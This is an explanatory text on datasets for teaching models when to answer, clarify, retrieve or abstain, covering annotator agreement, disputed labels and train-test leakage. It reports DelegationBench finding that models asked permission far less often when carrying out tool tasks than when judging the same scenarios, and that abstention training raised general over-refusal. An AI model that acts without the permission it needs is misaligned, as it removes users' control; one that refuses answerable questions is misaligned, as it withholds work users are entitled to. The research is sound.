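1. One worker plays the user. For the first turn, this person reads the opening of a Wikipedia article and asks something it doesn't answer.
2. Two other workers separately search Wikipedia, choose up to four paragraphs as evidence and write a reply. Each also classifies the reply as a direct answer, a clarification, a "relevant answer" that only partly meets the request, or no information.
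3. A validator checks both replies and their classifications, then judges which reply is more comprehensive.
4. The more comprehensive reply continues the conversation. If they tie, one goes forward at random.

Workers answered directly in 71.5% of turns, asked for clarification in 12.7%, gave partial information in 13.1% and reported finding nothing in 2.7%. Their bonus for comprehensive replies may have discouraged clarifying questions, which usually contain less information than answers.

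When the validator rated two replies as equally comprehensive, the workers had chosen different kinds of reply 23% of the time. In 82% of those cases, they had selected different evidence. Asked about the health consequences of oats, one worker used the article on oat sensitivity and asked which type of problem the user meant, while the other used the article on oats and answered. Workers chose different kinds of reply from the same evidence in only about 4% of the equally comprehensive pairs (18% of 23%). In one of these, both workers learned that PepsiCo's main rival is Coca-Cola in drinks and Kraft in snacks. One asked which market the user meant, and the other named both rivals.

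Giving every annotator the same documents would therefore probably remove many disputes, but perhaps not all 82%, because some annotators may have chosen their evidence to fit a reply they already had in mind.

The partial-information class matches none of the four actions, so its examples need relabelling one at a time. In one reply, a worker wrote that *The Matrix* was "not explicitly adapted from another work" but drew on other sources, which answers the user's question. Another worker found no controversy about a film's directors and described one about their film instead. That reply is an abstention with some related information, although the second worker classified much the same content as a direct answer.

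### Cohen's kappa and the easy examples

Two annotators will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one label is much more common than the other. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce.

To check ClariEdge's labels, two of its authors independently marked 80 test examples as ambiguous or clear. They agreed on 76 (95%), and He and colleagues report a kappa of 0.875, which is "almost perfect" agreement by a common convention. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. For example, if one annotator marked 20 examples as ambiguous and the other marked 24, random labelling at those rates would have both choosing "ambiguous" on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of examples and "clear" on 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%, for a chance agreement of 60%. Kappa would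 then be (0.95 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.875.

Agreement differed by class:

| Class | Examples | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 20 | 100% |
| Easy negatives | 40 | 100% |
| Hard negatives | 20 | 80% |

Half the sample was easy negatives, on which disagreement was very unlikely. Without them, raw agreement falls to 90% and kappa to 0.80. Adding more easy examples would have raised both figures without making any label more reliable.

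Agreement by class also affects how to interpret the model scores. The two authors agreed on 80% of the 20 hard negatives. If the labels they agreed on match the dataset's, each author matched the dataset on 90% of the hard negatives on average. The fine-tuned Granite model scored 96.2% on that class. It had probably learned to apply the dataset's conventions better than two of the people who wrote them, so a further gain on that class would be weak evidence of better judgement. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 80% agreement runs from about 58% to 92%. Annotators from outside the project might also have disagreed more.

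A dataset's documentation should therefore give the raw agreement and number of examples for each class. Kappa doesn't work within a single class. If one annotator marks all 20 hard negatives as clear and the other marks 16, they agree on 80% of them, but chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0. Kappa can still describe a mixed sample of borderline examples, such as the ambiguous questions and hard negatives together.

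### Five ways to treat a disputed example

Suppose ten annotators label the question about splitting parental leave. Five choose "clarify", because they would ask whether the manager has already agreed. Three would answer from the handbook and two would abstain. Nobody chooses "retrieve", because no other document covers the matter. There are five common ways to treat such an example:

- *Majority vote* keeps the most popular label, "clarify".
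- *Adjudication* gives the decision to another person, who reads the annotators' reasons. CLAMBER works this way, with four experts checking each example and a fifth resolving their differences. Here the adjudicator might choose "answer", because "Normally not, but your manager can approve it" tells the employee everything she asked.
- An *acceptable set* allows more than one action. If an action needs at least three of the ten votes, the set is "clarify" and "answer".
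- A *distribution*, or soft label, keeps the vote shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.
- *Exclusion* removes the example.

The choice affects both training and scoring. Suppose the model gives "clarify" a probability of 0.60, "answer" 0.20, "abstain" 0.15 and "retrieve" 0.05. The usual training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the target's probability, so a confident mistake has a high loss.

| Treatment | Training loss | Score for clarifying | Score for answering | Score for abstaining |
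|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.51 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjudication ("answer") | 1.61 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Acceptable set | 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Distribution | 1.12 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Exclusion | None | None | None | None |

For the acceptable set, the loss is −ln(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.22. For the distribution, it is the vote-weighted average of the three separate losses, 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.2 × 1.90 = 1.12.

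The direction in which each loss moves the model matters more than the size of the loss. Training on the majority vote raises the probability of "clarify" from 0.60 towards 1, while training on the distribution lowers it towards 0.50. Training on the acceptable set only raises the combined probability of "clarify" and "answer" towards 1, and the rest of the training data determines the split between them.

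A language model's training target is usually a single piece of text, so it can't represent a vote split between clarifying, answering and other actions. Developers can instead train on one vote at a time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares training on the full distribution with sampling a single label for each pass through the data, and shows that the two have the same objective on average. In the worked example, a "clarify" vote pushes the model's score for that action up by 0.40, and any other vote pushes it down by 0.60. Each happens half the time, so the average push is 0.10 downwards, the same as with the full distribution. A second method cycles through the actual votes in a shuffled order. If fine-tuning makes only three passes, however, training will cover only three of the ten votes, and developers may prefer to include all ten copies of the example, each with a tenth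 of the usual weight. In either case, somebody has to write a reference response for every action that received a vote.

Scoring against a distribution can also mislead. If credit is proportional to votes, a model that always clarifies scores 0.5 on this example. A model that matches the annotators, by clarifying half the time, answering 30% of the time and abstaining 20%, averages only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. This scoring rewards a model for ignoring the disagreement. Measuring the distance between the model's probabilities and the vote shares instead favours the model that matches the annotators, because its distance is zero.

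Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, found that the training loss in the table, called cross-entropy, can produce paradoxical results when developers use it as a score. For instance, a model that perfectly matches the votes in the worked example has a loss of 1.03, which is worse than the 0.69 for a model that gives the right action only a 50% chance on an undisputed example. They also assessed Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages, and Euclidean distance, which uses their squares. Both would give the perfect match a score of zero.

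### Whether to keep the disagreement

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for keeping annotator disagreement in the training data. A majority vote gives a 5–3–2 split the same label as a 10–0–0 one, so a model trained on that label learns to predict it with high confidence even when annotators disagreed. Experiments by Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) also support this. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* compares 14 training methods on six datasets with several annotations per example. Training on either the separate annotations or the soft labels gave the best results across the paper's measures.

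Some of the benefit in such experiments could come from collecting new and better labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated this effect from the benefit of using the full distribution of votes by training image classifiers on the original labels, then on a new majority vote, then on the full distribution. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, almost all the gain came from the distribution. Testing against the new labels instead of the original ones also raised measured accuracy on the harder images by about 3%, without any change to the models.

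These results come from classification tasks such as naming a digit, whereas an assistant has to choose one action for a user. A model that has learned the 5–3–2 split and samples its replies will ask one employee a clarifying question, answer the next and send a third to her manager, although all three asked the same thing. If it always takes the most probable action, it will ask for clarification every time, as it would after training on the majority vote. Keeping the distribution is most useful when the system uses the probabilities, for example to apply a stricter threshold to close cases.

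Votes can also record mistakes. In CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by many people, 33 people called a picture of a deer a dog, 13 called it a deer and 4 called it a horse. Neither the majority label nor the distribution of votes is a good target for that picture. Votes from small panels are also a poor estimate of what annotators in general would choose. If 80% of qualified annotators would pick "clarify", a panel of three will pick it unanimously only 51% of the time. Even with ten votes, five for "clarify" are compatible with true support from about 24% to 76%.

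Whatever a dataset uses as a target, it should also store the individual votes and the reasons for them, since this takes almost no effort. The reasons often show that annotators read different documents or made different assumptions about how harmful a wrong answer would be. Developers can add both details to the record before a second round of labelling. Adjudication suits disputes that a clearer rule would settle, provided that the rule is then added to the instructions. For the remaining disputes, a set of acceptable labels is a sensible default in a test, since it doesn't penalise a model for making a choice that many annotators made. To calculate macro F1, developers can treat the model's choice as the correct label if it is in the set, and use the majority label otherwise.

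Disputed examples, like borderline ones, are safer to exclude from training than from a test. When Wu and colleagues broke down their results by type of reply, they left out the 16% of test examples whose two reference replies were of different types. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) says that even most papers proposing methods for learning from disagreement score them against single labels, and recommends also reporting scores that take the disagreement into account. Reporting results separately for unanimous and disputed examples would also help.

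### When agreement with annotators misleads

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how much a model's agreement with human labels reveals about the model. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios in which an assistant might send an email, delete a file or buy something. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Asking for permission differs from clarifying, because the assistant may know every fact and still need the user's approval. In one pair of scenarios, a user wants generated files cleared out of a folder. The assistant can reasonably move them to the Trash, but may need to check before deleting them permanently.

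Three computer-science students labelled every scenario. They were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70 and chose three different labels on 7. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works for more than two annotators, was 0.44 for the four labels and 0.54 for the simpler choice between acting and not acting. Pochampally released the individual votes without adjudicating them. He then compared ten models' choices with the majority label and found three ways in which agreement with that label was misleading.

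**A crude keyword rule scored well.** It checks for phrases that suggest missing information, then for risky words, and otherwise acts. It agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models. But when a single feature of a scenario changed, such as whether the user could undo the action, the rule changed its decision in only 9 of 48 pairs, while the models responded as intended in 22 to 34. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, so its score shows only that a shallow method can do this well, not that the models used one.

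**The wording of the question changed the models' decisions.** The models judged 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats. The rate at which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by as much as 52.5 percentage points across formats. Claude Opus 4.8 varied least, by 4.2 points.

**Models asked less when they had to do the task.** Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had the highest agreement with the students, chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements. When given the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools, it stopped to ask in 4.2% of runs. The rate fell for all ten models. The second test also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

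In the test with paired scenarios, the students' votes moved in the intended direction in only 20 of the 48 pairs, fewer than for any of the models. Either the students overlooked differences that matter, or the benchmark's designer expected some differences to matter more than they do. A model's responsiveness therefore shows that it noticed a change, but not that it made the right decision.

DelegationBench also shows that model rankings can depend on how disputed labels are handled. Qwen 3.6 27B came seventh in agreement with the majority label but third when Pochampally compared each model's spread of decisions with the students' votes. It was also the least consistent model, giving the same decision all five times on only 53% of scenarios. That inconsistency probably explains part of its rise, because it can resemble human disagreement even when the two are unrelated.

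When an example is written to omit a necessary fact, its label should rest on that design, which is better evidence than three people's votes. Twelve scenarios omit a fact this way, for example by asking the assistant to move "the final report" when two files have that name. The models requested the missing information in all 600 attempts, but the students' majority label was "request" for only eight of the twelve scenarios. Three were labelled "act" and one was unresolved.

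Other disputes disappear once someone states when the model should ask. On a further set of cases with written rules for this, three of the models chose correctly between acting and asking 97–100% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of case.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Models also tend to answer ordinary questions that they can recognise as ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, now old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they were simply given the questions, typically more than 95% of their replies contained an answer, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

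Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer, although the second answer would appear in those passages. In the judgement test, the passages mainly made models more likely to label a question clear. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting text as a sign that they can answer.

The title overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". The second test instructed the models to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions. The labels come from AmbigQA, where a reply that covers every reading can be better than a clarifying question. The analysis didn't separate such replies from guesses at one reading. Newer models can also treat clear questions as ambiguous, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ClariEdge's hard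 negatives when instructed to look for ambiguity.

Even so, a large difference between the two tests is a reason to train on the behaviour itself. A record with the prompt "Is this question ambiguous?" and the target "yes" trains a model to classify questions, but the model may still answer them as before. The prompt should contain the user's question as the user would type it, with any documents the system would have retrieved, and the target should be the clarifying question.

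## Overlap between training and test items

A held-out test can't show how well a model chooses actions in new situations if the same situations appeared in the model's training data. *Leakage* is any route by which information about test items or their labels reaches the model, so that its score overstates its performance on new cases. One route is *overlap*, where training items repeat, paraphrase or share material with test items. Another is a surface cue that predicts the label, such as a question's length, which can cause leakage even when no item appears twice.

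### What training and test items can share

The parental-leave question can overlap in at least six ways:

| Overlap | Example | What the model can memorise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Both sides contain "How much parental leave do I get?", with the same page and the label "clarify" | The whole record, including its label |
| Paraphrase | The test asks "What's my parental leave allowance?" with the same page | The label and response, if the model recognises the question |
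| Shared seed item | Training has the "clarify" version, and the test has the version in which the employee works in Lisbon | The wording of the question, which needs a different label in the test |
| Shared passage or conversation | Training asks about leave in Portugal and the test asks about leave in Canada, with the same handbook page | The contents of the page, and the label that questions about it usually have |
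| Shared entity | Both sides ask about the Lisbon office, using different pages | Facts about the office, and the label that usually goes with its name |
| Earlier training data | The model learned from a website that had published the test, long before anyone fine-tuned it | The question, the reference answer and, if the site lists it, the label |

Action labels are easier to memorise than ordinary answers because there are only four of them. A model only needs to link something recognisable in the prompt to a label, so it may be able to predict the label even if training and test questions share only a passage. Suppose a handbook's pension chapter gives different terms for each country, and nine out of ten training questions about it are labelled "clarify". A model can then do well on test questions about that chapter by always asking for clarification.

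A seed item shared between training and test can raise or lower the score. If a model has memorised that "How much parental leave do I get?" goes with "clarify", it will ask a needless question when the test version mentions Lisbon, which lowers the score. But developers often write several paraphrases of each version, and a training paraphrase with the same label as the test record can raise the score. With five paraphrases under each label and a random split that puts 20% of records in the test set, the chance that a test record has no such paraphrase in training is well below 1%.

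Training can also change which action is right. The "answer" version of the leave question teaches the model that employees in Portugal get 24 weeks. If the test contains the version without the handbook page, the model may now answer "24 weeks" from memory and be marked wrong for not retrieving. That is fair if the figure changes every January, but for a fact that never changes, the "retrieve" label is out of date.

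Test leakage occurs when a model learned the answer from the test question or a close copy. A correct reply is then little evidence of how the model will handle other questions. Knowing the fact from another source isn't leakage in itself. For example, a model that read in a history book that Portugal joined the European Community in 1986 can use that knowledge with real users too.

### How much overlap adds to a score

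Let *o* be the share of test items that have a duplicate in training, *a* the model's accuracy on those items and *b* its accuracy on the rest. Then

reported score = *o* × *a* + (1 − *o*) × *b*

and the amount by which this overstates performance on new items is *o* × (*a* − *b*).

Suppose 30% of test items have a training duplicate. A fine-tuned model scores 95% on those and 60% on the others, while the model before fine-tuning scored 58% on both:

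| | Items with a duplicate | New items | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| After fine-tuning | 95% | 60% | 70.5% |
| Gain | 37 points | 2 points | 12.5 points |

The model scores 95 on the 30% of test items that overlap with the training data and 60 on the new items, so its reported score is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5. This is 10.5 points too high as a measure of performance on new items. Fine-tuning appears to have added 12.5 points, but it added only 2 on new items.

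The first row matters because questions with duplicates are often about popular subjects, which makes them easier. If the original model had scored 70% on them and 58% on the rest, 12 points of the fine-tuned model's 35-point difference might have come from easier questions. Overlap would then account for about 0.3 × (35 − 12) = 6.9 points of the fine-tuned model's overall score instead of 10.5.

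Overlap can also put models in the wrong order. A second model that memorises less might score 75% on the duplicated items and 66% on the new ones, or 68.7% overall. It would rank below the first model even though it scored 6 points higher on the new items.

An incomplete search for duplicates leaves scores partly inflated. If a developer finds and removes only half of the duplicates, the test still contains 15 duplicated items for every 70 new ones, and the first model scores 66.2% on it. The developer may report this as the score without overlap, but it's 6.2 points too high.

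The formula applies to accuracy, but macro F1 can rise much more because a few memorised items can greatly raise the F1 of a rare action. In the confusion matrix from the beginning, the model abstained on only two of the eight questions that required it. If it had memorised the labels of the three it answered instead, accuracy would rise from 0.73 to 0.76 and macro F1 from 0.57 to 0.67.

### Two early studies of question answering

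*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) measured overlap in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, using systems that are now very old. WebQuestions, like Natural Questions, consists of questions from a search engine. All three datasets had been split at random and had no exact duplicates.

For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, the researchers collected up to 50 training questions with a similar answer. Annotators then looked for duplicates, meaning training questions that asked the same thing and had the same answer. Two annotators agreed on 93% of a sample of 100, with a kappa of 0.85. They found a duplicate for 27.5% of the WebQuestions sample, 32.5% of the Natural Questions sample and 33.6% of the TriviaQA sample. In a sample of 100 duplicates, 81 differed from the test question by only a word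 or two. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" appears in the training set as "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

An answer can also appear in training with a different question. Between 58% and 72% of test questions had an answer that was somewhere in the training set, so Lewis and colleagues scored each system separately on three groups of questions. These are the percentages correct on Natural Questions:

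| System | All questions | Duplicate question in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which searches Wikipedia | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B, answering from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, answering from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

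BART did no better than a program that copied answers from the training set. More than four-fifths of BART's correct answers came from the third of test questions that had duplicates in the training set. Fusion-in-Decoder beat T5-11B by about 15 points overall, but by about 26 points on questions without a duplicate (roughly 41% to 15%, weighting the last two columns by their share of the test). The overall scores therefore made retrieval look much less useful than it was on new questions.

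Some of the drop across the columns reflects difficulty. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to appear in training, so the last column contains more obscure answers. Difficulty can't easily explain why T5-11B did better than Fusion-in-Decoder on the duplicated questions and far worse on the others, since both systems were tested on the same questions.

Every action label appears in training, so an action dataset has no equivalent of the last column. A model can therefore score above zero on new questions without any judgement, and its score will usually appear to drop less than BART's between duplicated and new questions. Copying the label of the most similar training question is still a useful baseline. If it does nearly as well as the fine-tuned model, the test scores may reflect memory.

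The second study, *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021), found even more overlap in ELI5, a dataset of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". ELI5's creators had tried to remove repeated questions by comparing their wording, but this hadn't worked. For each of 300 validation questions, the researchers used a search model to find the seven most similar training questions. Three crowdworkers judged whether each pair asked approximately the same thing, and the researchers checked the judgements. By majority vote, 81% of the validation questions had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all had a training question on a similar topic.

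This figure is less certain than those from Lewis and colleagues because the crowdworkers' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.29, and "approximately" the same question is a looser standard than the same question with the same answer. An automatic paraphrase detector marked 43.6% of the whole validation set as overlapping, although the researchers noticed that it often missed paraphrases with very different wording.

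They then compared their own system's performance on questions with and without a training paraphrase:

| How they identified paraphrases | Measure | With a paraphrase | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement, 300 questions | First document found was a relevant one | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| Human judgement, 300 questions | Similarity of the answer to a reference | 24.3 | 24.8 |
| Automatic detector, about 1,500 questions | First document found was a relevant one | 17.0% | 10.4% |
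| Automatic detector, about 1,500 questions | Similarity of the answer to a reference | 24.6 | 24.2 |

Overlap seems to have helped the search a lot but hardly changed the written answers. With the human judgements, the formula gives an inflation of about 7 points in the search score (0.81 × 8.7). This estimate is rough because only 53 questions had no paraphrase. With the detector's labels, the formula gives about 3 points, perhaps because the detector missed some paraphrases. If the 81% figure is right, about two-thirds of the questions the detector treated as new had paraphrases in training.

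Memorisation may have affected the written answers even though their scores were similar, because the similarity measure, ROUGE-L, is a poor guide to quality. It compares the sequence of words in an answer with that in a reference. An answer that repeated the question five times scored 20.0, higher than two published systems. Human judges strongly preferred the human-written answers to the system's, although the system's scored higher.

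In another experiment, Krishna and colleagues replaced the documents their system had found with random ones. The similarity score barely changed (24.4 and 24.2), and people had no clear preference between the two sets of answers. They suggest that overlap was part of the reason, since a system that has seen a question in training doesn't need to look up the answer. Overlap could also distort the "retrieve" label when developers test a model with and without documents to decide whether a search helps. If the model has already been trained on paraphrases of the same questions, searches will look unnecessary, and questions that should be labelled "retrieve" will be labelled "answer".

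### Overlap with earlier training

The developers of an action dataset can control their own training set, but the model has usually been through two earlier stages. In *pretraining*, it learned from a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, and in *post-training*, it learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Either stage may have included a published test or something close to it, and the developers of most leading models don't release the data needed to check.

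Kirichenko and colleagues warn of one such case in AbstentionBench. One of the benchmark's 20 sources is CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with. CoCoNot's training split is part of the Tülu models' post-training data, so the benchmark contains questions that resemble some of the training data for the Tülu and OLMo models. This overlap is weaker than exact duplication because the test questions may be new to the models, but they came from the same process as the training questions and call for the same kind of reply.

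This warning affects how to interpret one of the benchmark's experiments. The researchers tested Tülu after each stage of post-training to see which stages taught it to abstain. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the first two stages but worsened on questions with missing context. They suggest that the post-training data had too few questions of that kind. If so, the improvement on the other kinds may also reflect what was in the data and might not carry over to unanswerable questions from elsewhere. The warning doesn't include an estimate of the size of the effect.

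Memorising test problems usually raises a model's score, but it can lower the score on a test of abstention. AbstentionBench contains maths and science problems that are unanswerable because their context was removed. Suppose the original problem is "A baker sold 48 loaves on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many loaves did the baker sell in total?" and the altered version keeps only the question. A model that memorised the original in pretraining might answer "72", which the benchmark counts as a failure to abstain.

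The paper describes reasoning models inventing the missing context and then giving a definite answer. A model recalling the original problem would look the same. Developers could distinguish the two by checking how often the model's answer to an altered problem matches the answer to the original, because a model that invented the context would rarely arrive at the same answer.

*Abstain-R1* similarly suggests that models seldom abstain on unanswerable questions made from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, because earlier exposure to the exam may make the questions appear answerable. DeepSeek-R1 never refused one of these questions, but refused 14.3% of the unanswerable questions about Carnatic music, a subject that is rare in pretraining data. But DeepSeek-V3 refused 18.8% of the MMLU questions and 17.5% of the music questions. The subjects also differ in ways other than familiarity, so these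 figures are weak evidence for contamination.

Public tests become less reliable as they age, because each new model may have been trained on pages that reproduce or discuss them. AbstentionBench is entirely public, and Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that its scores may become inflated over time.

### Training and test data from one pipeline

*Abstain-R1* illustrates how hard it can be to tell from a paper's description whether the training and test sets are separate. It first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on about 4,600 examples from twelve of AbstentionBench's sources. It then trained the model by rewarding good responses to problems from SUM, a collection of maths problems in answerable and unanswerable pairs. The main test, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 examples. It uses the same twelve sources and the same procedure for writing reference replies, and adds SUM's own test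 split.

According to the paper, the training and test splits of SUM don't overlap, but its description of how the two sets were built gives no similar assurance for the other twelve sources. For training, 100 examples were sampled from most sources and 1,000 from UMWP, a set of maths word problems. The test set was built by the same process, with a smaller sample from UMWP.

The training examples may well have been excluded before the test was sampled. If they weren't, the test would almost certainly repeat some of them. AbstentionBench keeps at most 3,500 examples from each source. If 1,000 training examples are drawn from a pool of 3,500 and the test is then drawn from the same full pool, about 29% of the test items will be copies of training examples on average. With 100 training examples, the figure is about 3%.

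Even if no example appears twice, the sources make other kinds of overlap likely. UMWP's unanswerable problems are altered versions of answerable ones, so random sampling can put an original in the training set and its altered version in the test set. The same can happen with AbstentionBench's versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0, another of the twelve, has many questions about each passage, so the training and test sets can also share passages.

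The researchers ran the first stage for ten passes through the data and kept the version from the third, because it performed best on "Abstain-Test-SUM". The name suggests this is the SUM part of the final test. If so, they also used part of the test as a validation set, which would make the final score slightly too high even if the training and test sets shared no items.

The paper also reports two outside tests that its training never used. These are the percentages of unanswerable questions that the model refused:

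| Test | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4 | 68.1 | 58.7 points |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0 | 40.1 | 10.1 points |
| SelfAware | 82.3 | 91.4 | 9.1 points |

The gain is about six times as large on Abstain-Test, which resembles the training data, as on SelfAware. Most of this difference is better explained by how the original model performed on the two tests than by overlap, though overlap could produce the same pattern. On Abstain-Test, the original model refused 59.2% of the questions once the prompt included five worked examples, only one of them unanswerable. Its parameters hadn't changed, so it couldn't have memorised any training items. The examples mostly helped by showing what kind of response the test required. On SelfAware, the original model was already refusing 82.3% of the questions, which left little room to improve.

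The outside tests are therefore better evidence that the training works on new questions, and they suggest a gain of around 10 points. Some of that gain may come from the model becoming more reluctant to answer in general, since the share of answerable questions it refused on Abstain-QA also rose, from 15.3% to 16.8%.

An outside test is only useful if its questions are separate from the training data. CLAMBER takes many of its queries from AmbigQA, for example, and When2Call's test questions come from BFCL. A developer who trains on AmbigQA and tests on CLAMBER could report success on a supposedly new dataset that contains questions from the training set.

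### When duplicates barely matter

Duplicates don't always raise a score. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured their effect on programs that classify photographs of used data-centre hardware. This task has little to do with epistemic actions, but the experiment separates the effect of repeated items from the effect of who labelled them.

In an audit of nine public collections of electronic-waste images, 42% of the images were exact or altered copies of others in the same collection. After only the exact duplicates were removed, 49% of the remaining images had a near-duplicate in another collection, mostly because three of the collections were versions or re-uploads of one another. A model trained on one of these three and tested on another would have been tested on its training images.

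The researchers grouped near-duplicates in their own dataset, such as resized or watermarked copies of one photograph, and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. With a random split, 75% of the test images would have had a near-duplicate in the training set. An AI model, Qwen3.5, labelled the training images, and people labelled the test images.

About 37% of the test images had near-duplicates that the researchers had kept out of training. When they put these near-duplicates back and retrained the same classifier, its accuracy on the unchanged test set rose by less than 0.1 points, measured against the human labels. On the 3,588 affected images, it rose from 67.3% to 67.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. Measured against the AI model's labels, accuracy on the same test images rose by 3.0 points.

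The two results differ because a classifier that memorises a photograph also memorises its label, even if the label is wrong. Suppose the AI model labels a training photograph of a network card "storage controller", and makes the same mistake on a resized copy in the test. A classifier that has memorised the training photograph will give the copy the same wrong label. Its answer is marked correct if the answer key uses the AI model's label, and wrong if it uses a person's.

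Memorised labels couldn't have helped the classifier much on the human-labelled test. The AI model's label matched the human one on only 66% of all the test images, and the classifier was already right on 67.3% of the affected images before it was trained on any duplicates. Memorised labels would therefore have been about as accurate as the classifier's own predictions.

This explanation limits how far the result applies to other datasets. Lobandi and colleagues found that duplicates had almost no effect on the score when an AI model labelled the training data and people labelled the test data. If people had carefully labelled both, most memorised labels would have been correct, and the duplicates might have raised the score considerably. The experiment therefore doesn't show that human labels make overlap harmless.

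Macro F1 against the human labels rose by 1.3 points, but accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the rarer classes benefited somewhat, which would matter in an action dataset with few "abstain" examples. The additional photographs could also have helped just by adding training data, since removing near-duplicates within the training set lowered macro F1 by 1.7 points.

The effect looks much larger in a study of software that detects passwords and other secrets accidentally left in program code. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) examined the 200 characters on either side of each possible secret in SecretBench, a standard dataset for this task. Of the dataset's 97,479 samples, 69.3% had the same surrounding text as another sample, and another 8.7% were near-duplicates.

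They trained four models on a subset of 23,352 samples under three arrangements. The first split all the samples at random. The second kept only one copy of each exact duplicate. The third tested the models only on samples with no duplicate of either kind, and trained them mostly on the duplicated ones. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

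| Model | All samples | No exact copies | Tested on unique samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, all parameters trained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, only an added classifier trained | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LSTM | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The random forest missed 14% of the secrets in the first arrangement and 44% in the third. A company that chose it based on the first score would leave far more passwords exposed than it expected.

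Overlap probably explains only some of these drops, because the arrangements also changed the training and test data. Removing the exact copies more than halved the number of samples, to 10,226, and code that appears only once may be harder to classify than code that people copy between projects. Lobandi and colleagues kept their test fixed, so their experiment isolates the effect of duplicates much better.

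The labels may explain part of the contrast. Identical pieces of code presumably have the same label in SecretBench, so a memorised label would usually be right in the test.

### Machine-labelled actions

Whether overlap inflates the score for an action dataset depends on how often a memorised label matches the answer key. Suppose an LLM labels each situation with an action, agrees with careful human annotators 80% of the time, and always gives paraphrases the same label. A model trained on these labels chooses correctly on 75% of new questions, whichever answer key the developers use. If 30% of the test questions have a paraphrase in training and the model has memorised all of their labels, the scores are:

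| Answer key | Questions with a paraphrase | New questions | Reported score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM's labels | 100% | 75% | 82.5% | 7.5 points |
| Human labels | 80% | 75% | 76.5% | 1.5 points |

If the LLM agreed with people only 70% of the time, a model that memorised the LLM's labels would score lower against the human key than it would by making its own choices.

The second row doesn't require people to label the whole dataset. An LLM can label the training set if people label the test set without seeing how the LLM labelled it. Otherwise, some of the LLM's mistakes could end up in the test labels.

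Using the same LLM to label the training and test sets can inflate the score even if no question has a duplicate, because the trained model learns the LLM's habits. In *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi and colleagues), which kept duplicates from being split between the two sets, five classifiers averaged 71.0% accuracy against the LLM's labels and 64.4% against human labels. The difference was close to zero for a classifier trained on 5% of the data and grew to about 7 points with all of it. Accuracy against the LLM's labels kept rising with more data, while accuracy against human labels largely levelled off after the first quarter of the data.

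The reference replies in *Abstain-R1* raise the same concern. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the explanations of what was missing for both the training set and the main test. The fine-tuned model learned to give explanations like DeepSeek-V3's and was then scored on whether its explanations matched others DeepSeek-V3 had written. This affects explanation scores more than refusal scores, because the original datasets determined which questions were unanswerable.

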